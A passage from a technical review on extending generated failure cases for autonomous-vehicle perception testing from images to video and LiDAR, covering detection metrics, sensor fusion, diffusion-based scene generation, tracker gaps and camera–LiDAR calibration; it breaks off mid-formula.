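# Extending generated failure cases from images to video and LiDAR for testing autonomous-vehicle perception

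## Cameras, LiDAR and generated failure cases: the background

A generated failure case is synthetic sensor data on which an autonomous vehicle's perception system misses, misclassifies, misplaces or invents an object. The perception system is the software that turns sensor readings into a list of nearby cars, people and obstacles, which the vehicle uses to steer and brake. Engineers generate these cases to find weaknesses before they show up on the road. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* that most existing methods test one sensor at a time. Vehicles, however, use sequences of frames, usually from several cameras, and many also use LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Whether a failure in a single image carries over to video or LiDAR depends first on what each kind of data contains.

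### What the sensors record

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each recording the strength of the red, green and blue light that reached one spot on the sensor. Images show edges, colours and lettering in fine detail but don't measure distance directly. In an idealised camera, an object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height fH/Z, where f is the focal length, so a car twice as large and twice as far away as another covers the same pixels. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion for Auto Driving Perception*, explain that this lack of depth information makes it hard to locate objects in 3D with one camera, so some systems use pairs of cameras or successive frames instead.

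A video is a series of timestamped images. It records how things move across the picture, and the changing viewpoint as the vehicle drives gives further clues to distance, though not a direct measurement. The cameras in *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of drives through Boston and Singapore, take 12 frames a second, so a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.2 metres between frames. With several frames, software can also keep track of a cyclist who disappears behind a van. Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, class this as temporal understanding, one of four capabilities they consider essential for driving perception.

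A LiDAR scan produces a point cloud, a set of points that each have three coordinates and usually the strength of the return. The LiDAR on the nuScenes cars has 32 beams, turns 20 times a second and locates points to within about 2 centimetres. It records up to 1.4 million points a second, while the six cameras on the same car together record roughly 104 million pixels a second. The points thin out with distance. An annotated object may contain up to 12,000 points at three metres, but no more than about 100 at 80 metres. LiDAR does not record colour, so a red traffic light looks the same as a green one. Most lettering is lost too, although some road markings and signs show up in the strength of the return because materials differ in how strongly they reflect the laser.

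The same scan also fits into a range image, a grid with one row for each beam elevation, one column for each horizontal angle, and a distance in each cell. This is close to how the sensor works. Each laser shot returns one distance, and *Proteus* (2026), a paper on compressing LiDAR data, accordingly treats the point cloud as something derived from the range image. For a distance r, elevation φ and horizontal angle θ, the point lies at

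x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ.

A cell that holds a range of 20 metres, in the direction straight ahead and 2 degrees below the horizontal, therefore represents a point 19.99 metres in front of the sensor and 0.70 metres below it. Converting a range image to points loses no information, but *L3DR* (2026) explains that converting points to a range image can, because several points may land in one cell. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) keeps the nearest of them. Range images also matter here because they are laid out like pictures, so software built to generate video can process them with few changes. They do not record anything behind the first surface that a beam hits.

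### Object detection and its failures

Object detection means finding each object of interest, naming its class and drawing a box around it. A box in an image has a position, width and height in pixels, while a 3D box has three position coordinates, a length, width and height, and a heading. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and evaluators compare the boxes with those drawn by human annotators, which are called the ground truth.

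The usual measure of agreement between a predicted box and a labelled box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the predicted box is the right size but sits half its width to one side, the shared area is half a box and the total area is one and a half boxes. The IoU is then one third, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts detector errors by class and IoU, and four of its error types correspond to the failures that generated cases are meant to expose.

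| Failure | Rule in Bolya and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No detection accounts for a real object | A pedestrian in fog without a box |
| False object | IoU of at most 0.1 with every real object | A "car" on empty asphalt |
| Misplaced object | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A box around the cab of a lorry only |
| Misclassified object | Wrong class, IoU of at least 0.5 | A cyclist labelled as a pedestrian |

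Their other two types are duplicate boxes and boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong place. The boundaries between error types are conventions. Gao and colleagues count a detection as false only when it overlaps no real object, so a box with an IoU of 0.05 is a misplaced object in their scheme and a false detection in the table. A missed object leaves no box to inspect, so *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which estimates how likely each predicted box is to be wrong, has to count missed objects separately.

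Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its average precision (AP). They match each real object to at most one detection of the same class and count every leftover detection as false. Then they rank all detections by confidence and go down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after smoothing that gives each recall level the best precision reached at that level or any higher one. The mean AP over all object classes is called mAP.

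Detectors that make different kinds of errors can have the same AP. On a test set with 20 pedestrians, a detector that finds 16 and reports nothing else has an AP of 0.8. So does a detector that finds all 20 but ranks five false detections above them, since its precision at full recall is 20/25. The first detector could cause a car to hit someone, while the second could cause it to brake when no one is there. Bolya and colleagues built their toolbox because mAP combines such errors into one score. They measure the effect of each error type by correcting only that type and recording how much AP rises.

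Datasets also differ in how they compute mAP. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues replaced IoU with the distance between box centres on the ground, and averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Pedestrians and bicycles take up so little ground that a small shift reduces the IoU to zero, which makes it hard to compare camera-only detectors because their distance errors are large. mAP on nuScenes is therefore a different quantity from mAP on a dataset that uses IoU.

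### How camera and LiDAR data come together

Camera-LiDAR fusion combines camera and LiDAR data into one estimate of the scene. Designs combine the data at different stages, and the stage affects how a camera error enters the estimate. Gao and colleagues distinguish early, deep, late and weak fusion, and Huang and colleagues give an example of each in their survey.

Early fusion combines the data before the main detection network runs. In Painted PointRCNN, an image network first labels the pixels by class, and each LiDAR point is given the label of the pixel it falls on. If glare causes the image network to label a pedestrian as road, the 3D detector receives the points on the pedestrian's body labeled as road. Calibration errors and differences in sensor sampling rates can also put a correct label on the wrong point, and *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous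 Driving* (2019) describes early fusion as sensitive to both.

In deep fusion, each stream passes through its own layers, and the network merges the internal features, which are the arrays of numbers these layers compute. EPNet, for instance, estimates how important each image feature is so that it can reduce the influence of noisy ones. If it overestimates the importance of features from a patch damaged by glare, they distort the combined representation, and an engineer looking for the cause will find no wrong label that explains the error.

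Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the results. CLOCs, for example, uses the camera's 2D boxes to re-score the 3D boxes from LiDAR. If the camera detector misses a cyclist, no 2D box supports the LiDAR detection, so a low-confidence detection may drop below the cut-off, though a high-confidence one could well stay above it.

Weak fusion uses one sensor only to guide the search in the other sensor's data. F-PointNet takes each 2D box from the image, cuts out the wedge of the point cloud behind it (a frustum), and looks for an object there. If the image detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to define a frustum, so the pedestrian's LiDAR points never reach the 3D network, however clear they are.

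These routes follow from the designs, but how often an error gets all the way through has to be measured. The routes alone show that a camera detector's failure is weak evidence about a whole vehicle, because the same missed pedestrian could be permanently lost in F-PointNet but recovered in CLOCs.

### Diffusion models and inpainting

Many of the pictures used in such tests come from diffusion models, generators that turn random noise into data by removing the noise in steps. Training begins with real images. A fixed procedure adds a little noise to each, over and over, until nothing of the original remains. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard form of one step, which amounts to

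xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε,

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ε is fresh random noise and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses beforehand. With βₜ at 0.02, a step keeps about 99% of each pixel's value and adds a light grain. A neural network receives these noisy images and learns to estimate the noise in them.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of the estimated noise and repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. It is slow because the network has to run many times, but each step can be steered. A text prompt such as "street in heavy fog" can steer every step towards pictures that fit it. An object detector's error can also steer the process towards pictures on which the detector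 fails, so the tester doesn't have to find them by chance.

Inpainting applies the procedure to part of a picture. The user masks a region, and the model fills it starting from noise. The pixels outside the mask stay the same and guide the fill so that light and perspective match at the border. A tester can mask a patch of road to add an obstacle, or mask everything except the car to replace its surroundings. *AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, led by the US research organisation MITRE, that replaced a car's surroundings this way. The output is a set of pixel values, with no explicit 3D scene.

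### Why testers generate rare failures

Recorded driving contains very few of the scenes that testers most want. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for unusual situations, such as difficult construction zones, sudden cut-ins and debris on the road. Their automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept some 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original total. This figure depends on what the researchers chose to count as unusual. It also measures rare scenes rather than failures, since a detector may recognise a sofa on the motorway but miss an ordinary car against a low sun.

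More driving adds mostly common scenes, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) observes, so each further rare scene costs more to collect. Careful selection does not remove the imbalance either. Caesar and colleagues picked their 1,000 scenes by hand for interest, yet the most common object class still has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common. Waymo (2026), which has driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles, called events such as a tornado or a meeting with an elephant "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". Waymo was announcing its own scene generator at the time and had a reason to stress the point, but the mileage counts support the claim.

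ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers failures of this sort, where hazards arise from insufficient specification or performance. The ISO 26262 series covers faults such as broken parts. If a camera and computer have no faults but miss a pedestrian in fog, ISO 21448 applies.

### What a failing image leaves open

If a generator replaces the sunny street around a car with fog, the detector may no longer find the car. A single image doesn't show whether the car is parked, pulling away or rolling towards the camera. It also doesn't show how long the detector would miss the car, which it might find again in the next frame. Software that tracks objects over time could probably bridge a gap of a twelfth of a second, but it might not bridge a gap of two seconds.

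Distance is also at least partly undetermined. If the seed, the real image or recording behind the generated case, came from a vehicle with LiDAR, it has a recorded distance for the original car but not for the trees, kerbs and fog bank that the generator added. An object's height in the image is fH/Z, so a small tree nearby and a large one further off can fit the same pixels.

A generated image does not determine what LiDAR would have returned. A scan depends on the position, shape and reflectivity of every surface the beams hit, and on how fog affects the pulses. A tester could pair a generated foggy image with the original scan, but that scan was recorded on a sunny street. If a fusion system then fails, the cause may be the fog or a contradiction between the inputs that working sensors would never have produced. Gao and colleagues conclude that running an image test and a point-cloud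 test side by side does not test fusion, because a car in the image must have the same pose in the point cloud.

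## From a failing image to a failing video

A single failing image doesn't show how long the failure would last. Zarei and colleagues tried to find out by turning failing images into short videos and running an object detector on every frame. How much we can learn from those videos depends partly on how the images were produced.

### Steering an image towards failure

The program, called AUTHENTICATION, starts from a seed photograph of a white car, a semi truck or a drone. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in pictures, produces a mask of the object, and the program inverts the mask to cover everything else. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then inpaints the masked area to match a text prompt, such as fog, glare, snow, night or a dust storm. The object's pixels stay the same, so Zarei and colleagues attribute any new detection error to the surroundings. Leaving the object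 unchanged also makes the image somewhat less realistic, because a car photographed in clear air keeps its crisp outline in a foggy street.

To make failures more likely, the program adjusts the noise at each denoising step:

ε_optimized = ε + α · (∂L_od/∂zₜ) · (∂zₜ/∂ε)

Here ε is the noise and zₜ is the latent, a compressed array of numbers that Stable Diffusion refines and then decodes into a picture. L_od is the detection loss, which rises as the detector's classes and boxes get further from the correct ones. The first of the two derivatives measures how much the loss changes when the latent changes slightly, and the second measures how much the latent changes when the noise does. By the chain rule, their product measures how much the loss changes when the noise changes slightly. The step size α sets how far each adjustment goes.

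Suppose that raising one noise value slightly raises the latent by half as much, and that the loss rises twice as fast as the latent. The gradient of the loss with respect to that noise value is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. With a step size α of 0.1, the program raises the noise value by 0.1, and the loss rises by about 0.1. The program keeps the detector's weights fixed and changes the noise to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The resulting images target this particular detector, so a different one may well find the car.

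The program then filters and captions the images. The filter, meant to remove highly unrealistic scenes, uses detection confidence and several measures of similarity to the seed, but Zarei and colleagues give no cut-off values. To caption an image, they overlay it with a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the detector and ask GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, what might have misled the detector. The captions described the picture and heat map correctly for 99.19% of 123 car images. But for car images without a detection failure, the captions correctly indicated that there was none only 17.46% of the time (the true negative rate). An explanation in a caption, such as that the foliage misled the detector, is therefore at best a hypothesis to test.

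Inspecting the failing images by hand gave more specific clues. Fog, rain and low contrast were often associated with missed cars, and trees and signs were often associated with detections of objects that weren't there. When part of the road was visible behind a car's roof, the detector tended to label the car as a truck.

### The failure rate and the realism check

Zarei and colleagues report that 6.58% of the generated images caused detection failures. They don't give the count behind this figure, but it may be 5 out of 76, which is 6.58%, because their table of similarity scores covers 76 generated car images. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 15%. However, their caption test used 81 failing car images, more than the whole table contains, and finding that many at a 6.58% failure rate would take about 1,230 images. They also report no failure rate for images made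 from the same prompts without the gradient, so it is unclear how much the steering contributed.

Oddly, the table also lists the detector's confidence in the correct car detection, with a mean of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.58. The detector must have found the car in every image that has such a score. Either the table leaves out images where the detector missed the car entirely, or there were none among the 76, in which case the failures were wrong labels or detections of objects that weren't there.

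Zarei and colleagues found "no significant difference" in similarity scores between failing and other images, and take this as evidence that the failing images are realistic. But with five images in one group and 71 in the other, a test could reliably detect only large differences. At the usual 5% significance level, the two averages would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations apart for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the average failing image were less realistic by this measure than 80% of the others, the test would miss the difference more than half the time.

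The scores are also poor measures of realism because they compare each image with the seed. A slightly distorted copy of the seed would score better than a genuine photograph of the same car in snow. The columns for mean squared error and peak signal-to-noise ratio also appear to be swapped. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.055 corresponds to a ratio of about 12.6 decibels, but the table gives these figures the other way round.

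### What the video step tests

*ConsistI2V* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that turned the failing images into videos. The model takes an image and a text prompt and produces a video that begins with the image. In videos from earlier models of this kind, the subject or background often changed partway through, so Ren and colleagues tied every frame closely to the first.

Ren and colleagues used four methods to preserve the first frame's appearance throughout the video. The model receives the first frame without noise, while the other frames start as noise. Its attention layers, which let one part of the data draw on another, give every position in every later frame access to the whole first frame. Layers that link positions over time can also draw on a small window of the first frame around each position. Finally, the starting noise contains the first frame's layout.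 To create this noise, the program repeats the frame as a still video, adds noise, keeps only the coarse and slowly changing part, and combines it with random fine detail. When Ren and colleagues switched off both attention methods and removed the layout from the starting noise, the model could no longer preserve the first frame's appearance.

Zarei and colleagues gave this model a failing image, ran the detector on each frame of the resulting video and found that the failures persisted. They concluded that the cases last over time and are realistic for perception systems that use video. They do not state how many videos they made or in what share of the frames the detector failed.

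This persistence comes partly from the method. If yellow trees and low contrast confused the detector in the first frame, the model is designed to reproduce them in the sixteenth. The later frames are variations on one failure, so they add much less evidence than fifteen separate tests would. Ren and colleagues also found that their model sometimes produces little motion. It scored 37 on their measure of movement, against 64 for DynamiCrafter, another image-to-video model. In real traffic the view can change quickly. A car driving at 20 m/s towards a parked one gets from 40 metres away to 20 in a second, and the parked car's height in the image doubles. A detector that missed the parked car at 40 metres may find it well before the distance falls to 20.

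The conversion could itself cause failures. Ren and colleagues trained the model on 16-frame clips of 256 by 256 pixels, many of them with a watermark that can reappear in its output. Small or blurred cars are harder to detect against any background. A tester could check for this by applying the same conversion to the seed and to some generated images on which the detector succeeds. If the detector also missed cars in those videos, some of the failures would come from the conversion. Zarei and colleagues report no such comparison. Making longer videos would not solve this problem, and errors can build up from one clip to the next.

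They provide even less evidence for LiDAR. Their methods section says the framework can generate LiDAR failure cases, but they list LiDAR integration as future work and report no LiDAR experiment. The integration they outline would use point clouds to produce better image masks, but would not simulate LiDAR returns from the generated street.

### Scattered misses and long gaps

Even a realistic video with many missed detections may be harmless to a vehicle that uses a tracker, which is software that links detections across frames and estimates where each object will be next. Trackers exist partly because detectors are inconsistent from one frame to the next. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes detectors that often lose an object in the next frame even when little has moved, and uses a tracker to estimate where the missing object is. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video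 on small computers, calls these brief misses "detector flicker". It keeps a confirmed object through at most two missed frames in a row, if the detector's recent confidence in it was high.

The order of the misses therefore matters as much as their number. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, and its camera takes 10 frames a second. The car covers 2 metres per frame, or 40 metres in 20 frames. If the detector misses the vehicle in ten of those frames, the miss rate is 50% regardless of which ten they are. The table compares misses in every other frame with ten consecutive misses that have five detections before them and five after.

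| | Every other frame | Ten frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 50% | 50% |
| Longest run of misses | 1 frame, 2 m | 10 frames, 20 m |
| Average run of detections | 1 frame | 5 frames |
| Tracker that bridges two misses | Keeps the vehicle | No vehicle for at least 8 frames, 16 m |
| Tracker that gives up after nine misses | Keeps the vehicle | No vehicle for at least 1 frame, 2 m |

The entries are marked "at least" because a tracker may not restore an object at once. *Albireo* explains that some trackers treat a rediscovered object as tentative until the detector has found it several times. This keeps them from reacting to false detections, but it makes real gaps longer.

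*Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event-based cameras, reports two measures that distinguish such patterns: the longest run of consecutive misses for each object and the average length of an unbroken run of detections. In the example, the average run of detections is longer in the video with the dangerous gap, so a tester who used only that measure would prefer the wrong detector. The longest run of misses is more useful for safety, especially when converted into metres.

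How many consecutive misses it takes to cause a crash depends on the vehicle and the situation. In a safety case for a car approaching a stopped one, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses and that five more lead to a crash. The detector could therefore miss the stopped car in most frames without causing a crash if it found the car often enough in between, but 14 misses in a row would invalidate the safety argument.

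In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation and replaced its perception software with a model that randomly leaves a vehicle out of the list of detected objects. Separate settings control how much of the time the vehicle is missing and how long, on average, it stays detected or missing before that changes. They argue that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period.

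The videos of Zarei and colleagues begin with the failing image. If the failure is a missed car, the detector misses the car in the first frame, so a tracker has no earlier detection to carry forward. On the road, the vehicle would usually have detected the car in earlier frames, perhaps before driving into fog. The test can therefore be harsher than the situation it is meant to represent. To test a tracker fairly, the video should begin before the detector misses the car.

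Runtime monitors have a related weakness. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when an object keeps appearing and disappearing between frames. It could catch the car that vanishes in every other frame, but it would miss a car that the detector never finds, because that car does not flicker.

### Planning the danger before making the video

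Other researchers work in the opposite order. They first plan a vehicle's 3D position at each moment, then generate video of the planned scene. The planned motion can respect the physics of driving, and the correct position of every vehicle is known in every frame. Most of this work tests end-to-end planners, neural networks that take in camera images and output the path the car should follow. A planner can crash either because it failed to detect a vehicle or because it detected the vehicle but output a bad path.

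*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded nuScenes scenes and makes one background vehicle drive dangerously. A diffusion model trained on real driving paths proposes a batch of routes, and a simple physical model of a car simulates how the vehicle would follow them. The program then scores each route, penalising collisions most heavily, then leaving the road, and rewarding getting close to the tested car. It resamples the best routes, adds noise, denoises them and scores them again, for five rounds in all. The program keeps a scene only if the dangerous vehicle hits nothing and the tested car could have driven its original route safely. A video generator, MagicDriveDiT, then renders views from six cameras for the remaining scenes only. One scene of about 240 frames takes 819 seconds to make, nearly half of it for rendering, so rendering every candidate would take far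 longer.

The resulting dataset has 156 scenes. Xu and colleagues tested four planners on it, on the original nuScenes recordings, and on the same recordings re-rendered by the generator without a dangerous driver. The re-rendered set shows how much the generated images alone affect the planners. The table gives average collision rates over the three seconds that each planner looks ahead.

| Planner | Original recordings | Re-rendered | Dangerous driver | Dangerous driver ÷ re-rendered |
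|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12.3 |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19.1 |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% | 6.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% | 10.3 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published rates. They suggest that the dangerous driving caused far more of the extra collisions than the change to generated images did. The failures also carried over between planners. When Xu and colleagues kept only scenes in which one planner collided, each of the others collided in 45% to 85% of them.

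They did not test for missed vehicles, however. When they reviewed some of the failures of UniAD and SparseDrive, they found two common types. Either the planner predicted the other vehicle's motion wrongly, or it predicted it reasonably well and still chose an unsafe path. The tests were also open-loop, so the planner's decisions did not change what the cameras showed next. If the planner braked, the video would still come from a car that kept going.

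In a closed-loop test, the tested system's decisions do change the scene. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, built such a platform and run each recorded traffic scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion while the tested planner drives, and the program records its path. A prediction model then proposes 32 possible paths for one of the other vehicles, and the program gives each path τ a score:

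Score(τ) = p · c^(w_c) · e^(−w_j J), with c = γ^(t_c − 1)

Here p is the predicted probability of the path, t_c is the time step at which a vehicle following it would first hit the tested car, and J measures how jerky the motion is. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes early collisions count for more. With γ at 0.9, a collision at the first step gives c = 1, while one at the eleventh gives about 0.35. The weights w_c and w_j set the importance of collisions and smoothness. In the second run, the vehicle follows the highest-scoring path. Unlike Challenger's filter, the score does not account for whether the tested car could still escape.

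On more than 500 recorded segments, UniAD completed 86.7% without a dangerous vehicle and 39.8% with one. VAD fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. Geng and colleagues attribute a typical crash in these tests to the dangerous interaction, not to image quality. Their detection results give reason for caution, because UniAD's mAP for 3D detection was 37.93 on real nuScenes images but only 18.46 on their generated images. Comparing runs with and without the dangerous vehicle removes part of this problem, since both use generated images. It does not show whether the planner missed the dangerous vehicle because of a flaw in the image.

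MagicDrive, the model that Challenger's renderer extends, did worse in the same test, with an mAP of 14.54. The nearly unchanged collision rates on Challenger's re-rendered scenes therefore don't prove that the planners detected objects as well as before, since in ordinary traffic a planner can fail to detect many vehicles that are not in its way without colliding.

Geng and colleagues' platform is also too slow for studying flicker. It gives the planner two images a second, so a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres between images. The platform could show that a vehicle is missing for a second or more, but not whether a tracker would bridge a gap of a tenth of a second.

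*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reduces the risk of flawed images by reusing recorded scenes. Its program reconstructs a street from many small, soft-edged 3D blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and stores each vehicle as a separate object. It then moves one vehicle onto a collision course with the car that recorded the scene and plans how that car could swerve or brake. Because a vehicle recorded only from behind may look broken from the front, the program prioritizes vehicles already recorded from the angles it needs. A restoration model repairs remaining flaws in the rendered images.

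In 1,060 attempts across 53 recorded scenes, the program found a drivable collision course 979 times. It selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed the final checks. Theocharous and colleagues used 100 of them to train two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, which they then tested in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop simulator. SparseDrive's collision rate dropped from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's dropped only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Both planners' object-detection parts stayed fixed during training, so SparseDrive's gain came mainly from better planning.

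In 20 of the accepted scenarios, the two planners detected the threatening vehicle in more than 95% of the frames in which it was visible and between 5 and 35 metres away. Between 25 and 35 metres, SparseDrive detected it in 71.8% of such frames and UniAD in 65.0%. These figures are a poor measure of how often detectors fail in general, because one of the final checks removes scenes in which a detector cannot find the vehicle. The check makes sense for training a planner, which can't learn to avoid a car it doesn't detect, but Zarei and colleagues wanted to find such failures. A tester with the same aim would have to go through the rejected scenes and separate those with a badly rendered car from those in which the detector missed a well-rendered one.

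## What geometry, timing and weather require of matching sensor data

A scene planned in 3D includes a position for every vehicle, but a failing image does not. To pair either with a LiDAR scan, a tester has to work out which pixel each laser point belongs to and whether the laser light would have returned to the sensor.

### From a LiDAR point to a pixel

A LiDAR point p = (x, y, z) has coordinates relative to the LiDAR. Calibration supplies the numbers that convert them, first to coordinates relative to the camera and then to a pixel:

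(X, Y, Z) = R p + t

u = f X/Z + c_u, v = f Y/Z + c_v

R is a 3 × 3 matrix that rotates the LiDAR's axes onto the camera's, and t is a vector that accounts for the offset between the two sensors. Together they form the extrinsic calibration. After this transformation, X, Y and Z are the point's distances to the right of, below and in front of the camera. The intrinsic calibration describes the camera itself and includes the focal length f, in pixels, and the point (c_u, c_v) where the camera's line of sight meets the image. It usually also includes a correction for the lens, since real lenses bend straight lines slightly. The pixel's column and row are u and v.

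Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, (c_u, c_v) is (800, 450), and the camera sits half a metre below the LiDAR, facing the same way. A point 20 metres ahead of the LiDAR, 2 metres to its left and 1 metre below it has camera coordinates X = −2, Y = 0.5 and Z = 20, so it appears in the image at u = 700 and v = 475. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses the same projection to label a synthetic dataset. It projects the eight corners of each vehicle's 3D box into four cameras and draws a 2D box around the projected corners.

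The calculation can't be reversed to recover a point from its pixel, because the formula divides by Z. Pixel (700, 475) fits every point with X = −0.1 Z and Y = 0.025 Z, and these points form a straight line leading away from the camera. Objects of different sizes can also have the same height in the image. With this focal length, a car 1.5 metres high at 20 metres spans 1,000 × 1.5/20 = 75 pixels, and a lorry 3 metres high at 40 metres also spans 75. Both fill the same vertical angle, so they would take up about the same number of rows in a LiDAR range image, but the distances in the cells would differ by 20 metres.

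Software can estimate an object's distance from where the object meets the road. If the road is flat and the camera is h metres above it, an object whose base appears b pixels below the horizon is fh/b metres away. With the camera at 1.5 metres, the car's base is 75 pixels below the horizon and the lorry's is 37.5. But if the camera tilts by 1 degree, as it can when the vehicle brakes, the horizon moves by about 17 pixels. Software that doesn't correct for the tilt would place the lorry 27 or 75 metres away, depending on the direction.

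Neural networks combine many such clues. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) tested one called Depth Pro on KITTI, a dataset of real drives with LiDAR measurements. Its distances were off by 15% on average, compared with 5% for a network that also received sparse LiDAR points. They still chose Depth Pro because they needed distances for drawing fog into images, and the other network placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. At 20 metres, a 15% error is 3 metres. That hardly changes how foggy a car looks, but it would put the car's LiDAR points most of a car's length out of place.

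### Calibration and timing errors

Even when every distance is right, the camera and LiDAR data won't match if the calibration is off or the sensors record at different times. A rotation error of 1 degree shifts a point in the middle of the image by f tan 1°, or about 17 pixels, however far away the point is. The shift grows towards the edges, reaching about 24 pixels at 30 degrees off centre. An error in the offset between the sensors' positions matters mainly at close range. A delay between the sensors displaces anything that moves. For example, a car crossing at 15 m/s travels 0.75 metres in 50 milliseconds.

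| Error | Shift at 20 m | Shift at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 1 degree | 17 pixels (0.35 m) | 17 pixels (0.70 m) |
| Sideways offset of 5 cm | 2.5 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| Delay of 50 ms, car crossing at 15 m/s | 38 pixels (0.75 m) | 19 pixels (0.75 m) |

A half-metre-wide pedestrian is only 17 pixels wide at 30 metres, so a sideways rotation of 1 degree is enough to put all the pedestrian's LiDAR points on the background.

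Vibration, ageing and environmental stress can all cause calibration errors, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These errors can be hard to distinguish from delays. *Sparse2comm* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share sensor data, notes that both appear as a displacement in space, and this is also true within one vehicle. An offset of 38 pixels could come from a 50-millisecond delay or from a rotation of about 2 degrees. While the vehicle stands still, parked cars and buildings can be used to distinguish the two, since a rotation shifts them and a delay doesn't. Once the vehicle turns, a delay shifts them too. At a turning rate of 20 degrees per second, a 50-millisecond delay shifts them by 1 degree.

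Agreement between the sensors also doesn't prove that both are right. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares a LiDAR turned by +3 degrees relative to the vehicle with a camera turned by −3 degrees. Both errors produce the same misalignment between the two sensors, but they affected object detection differently, and the LiDAR's alignment with the vehicle seemed to matter more. This makes sense for a system that takes distances and positions from LiDAR, where a 3-degree error moves an object 40 metres away by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) recommends evaluating fusion systems with realistic calibration and timing errors, as fault-injection benchmarks do.

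A spinning LiDAR adds a timing problem because it measures different directions at different moments. At 20 turns per second, one turn takes 50 milliseconds, so points ahead of the vehicle and points behind it are measured 25 milliseconds apart. A vehicle driving at 20 m/s moves a metre during the turn. Software can correct for this using the vehicle's own motion, but the motion of other cars is usually unknown. If a car crossing at 15 m/s lies in the direction where one turn ends and the next begins, its two ends are measured 50 milliseconds apart, so it may look up to 0.75 metres too long or too short.

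Engineers can reduce the mismatch with the cameras by triggering each camera as the beams sweep past the middle of its view. For an object 50 degrees from the middle, the remaining difference is about 7 milliseconds, and the crossing car moves 10 centimetres in that time. FogDrive avoids the mismatch because its scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and each sample records all sensors at one simulated instant. The labels therefore fit exactly, but a fusion system tested on this data is not exposed to the small offsets that real sensors produce.

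### Hidden surfaces and missing returns

Suppose a tester adds a van to an image but leaves the LiDAR scan unchanged. The beams that should have hit the van still end on the road and buildings behind it, and their points project onto the van's pixels. A fusion system would then receive an image of a van paired with distances to the objects behind it. To make the scan match, the tester has to add points on the van and remove those in its shadow, the region the van hides from the laser.

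The LiDAR shadow behind an object widens with distance. A van 2 metres wide and 10 metres away leaves a gap 4 metres wide at 20 metres. The shadow's length on the ground depends on the heights of the sensor and the object. With a LiDAR 1.8 metres above a flat road, an obstacle 1 metre high at 10 metres hides the road behind it out to 22.5 metres from the sensor, while an obstacle taller than the LiDAR's height above the road hides it to the horizon. Ray casting, which follows each beam to the first surface in its path, can produce both the new object's points and the gap behind it.

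Because the sensors sit in different places, an object detected by one may be hidden from another. Beams from a roof-mounted LiDAR may pass over a parked car and hit a pedestrian whom the car hides from a lower camera. The projection formula still assigns a pixel to each of the pedestrian's points, but those pixels show the parked car. A tester therefore has to check whether a nearer surface blocks the camera's line of sight before matching a point to a pixel. Panwar and colleagues label a vehicle only if it is within 100 metres and has at least five LiDAR points on it, and they use the same test for all four cameras. They acknowledge that this works only if the cameras are close to the LiDAR.

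A beam that reaches a surface must also send enough light back. For an object wider than the beam, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, give the received power as

P = C P₀ ρ cos ψ / R²

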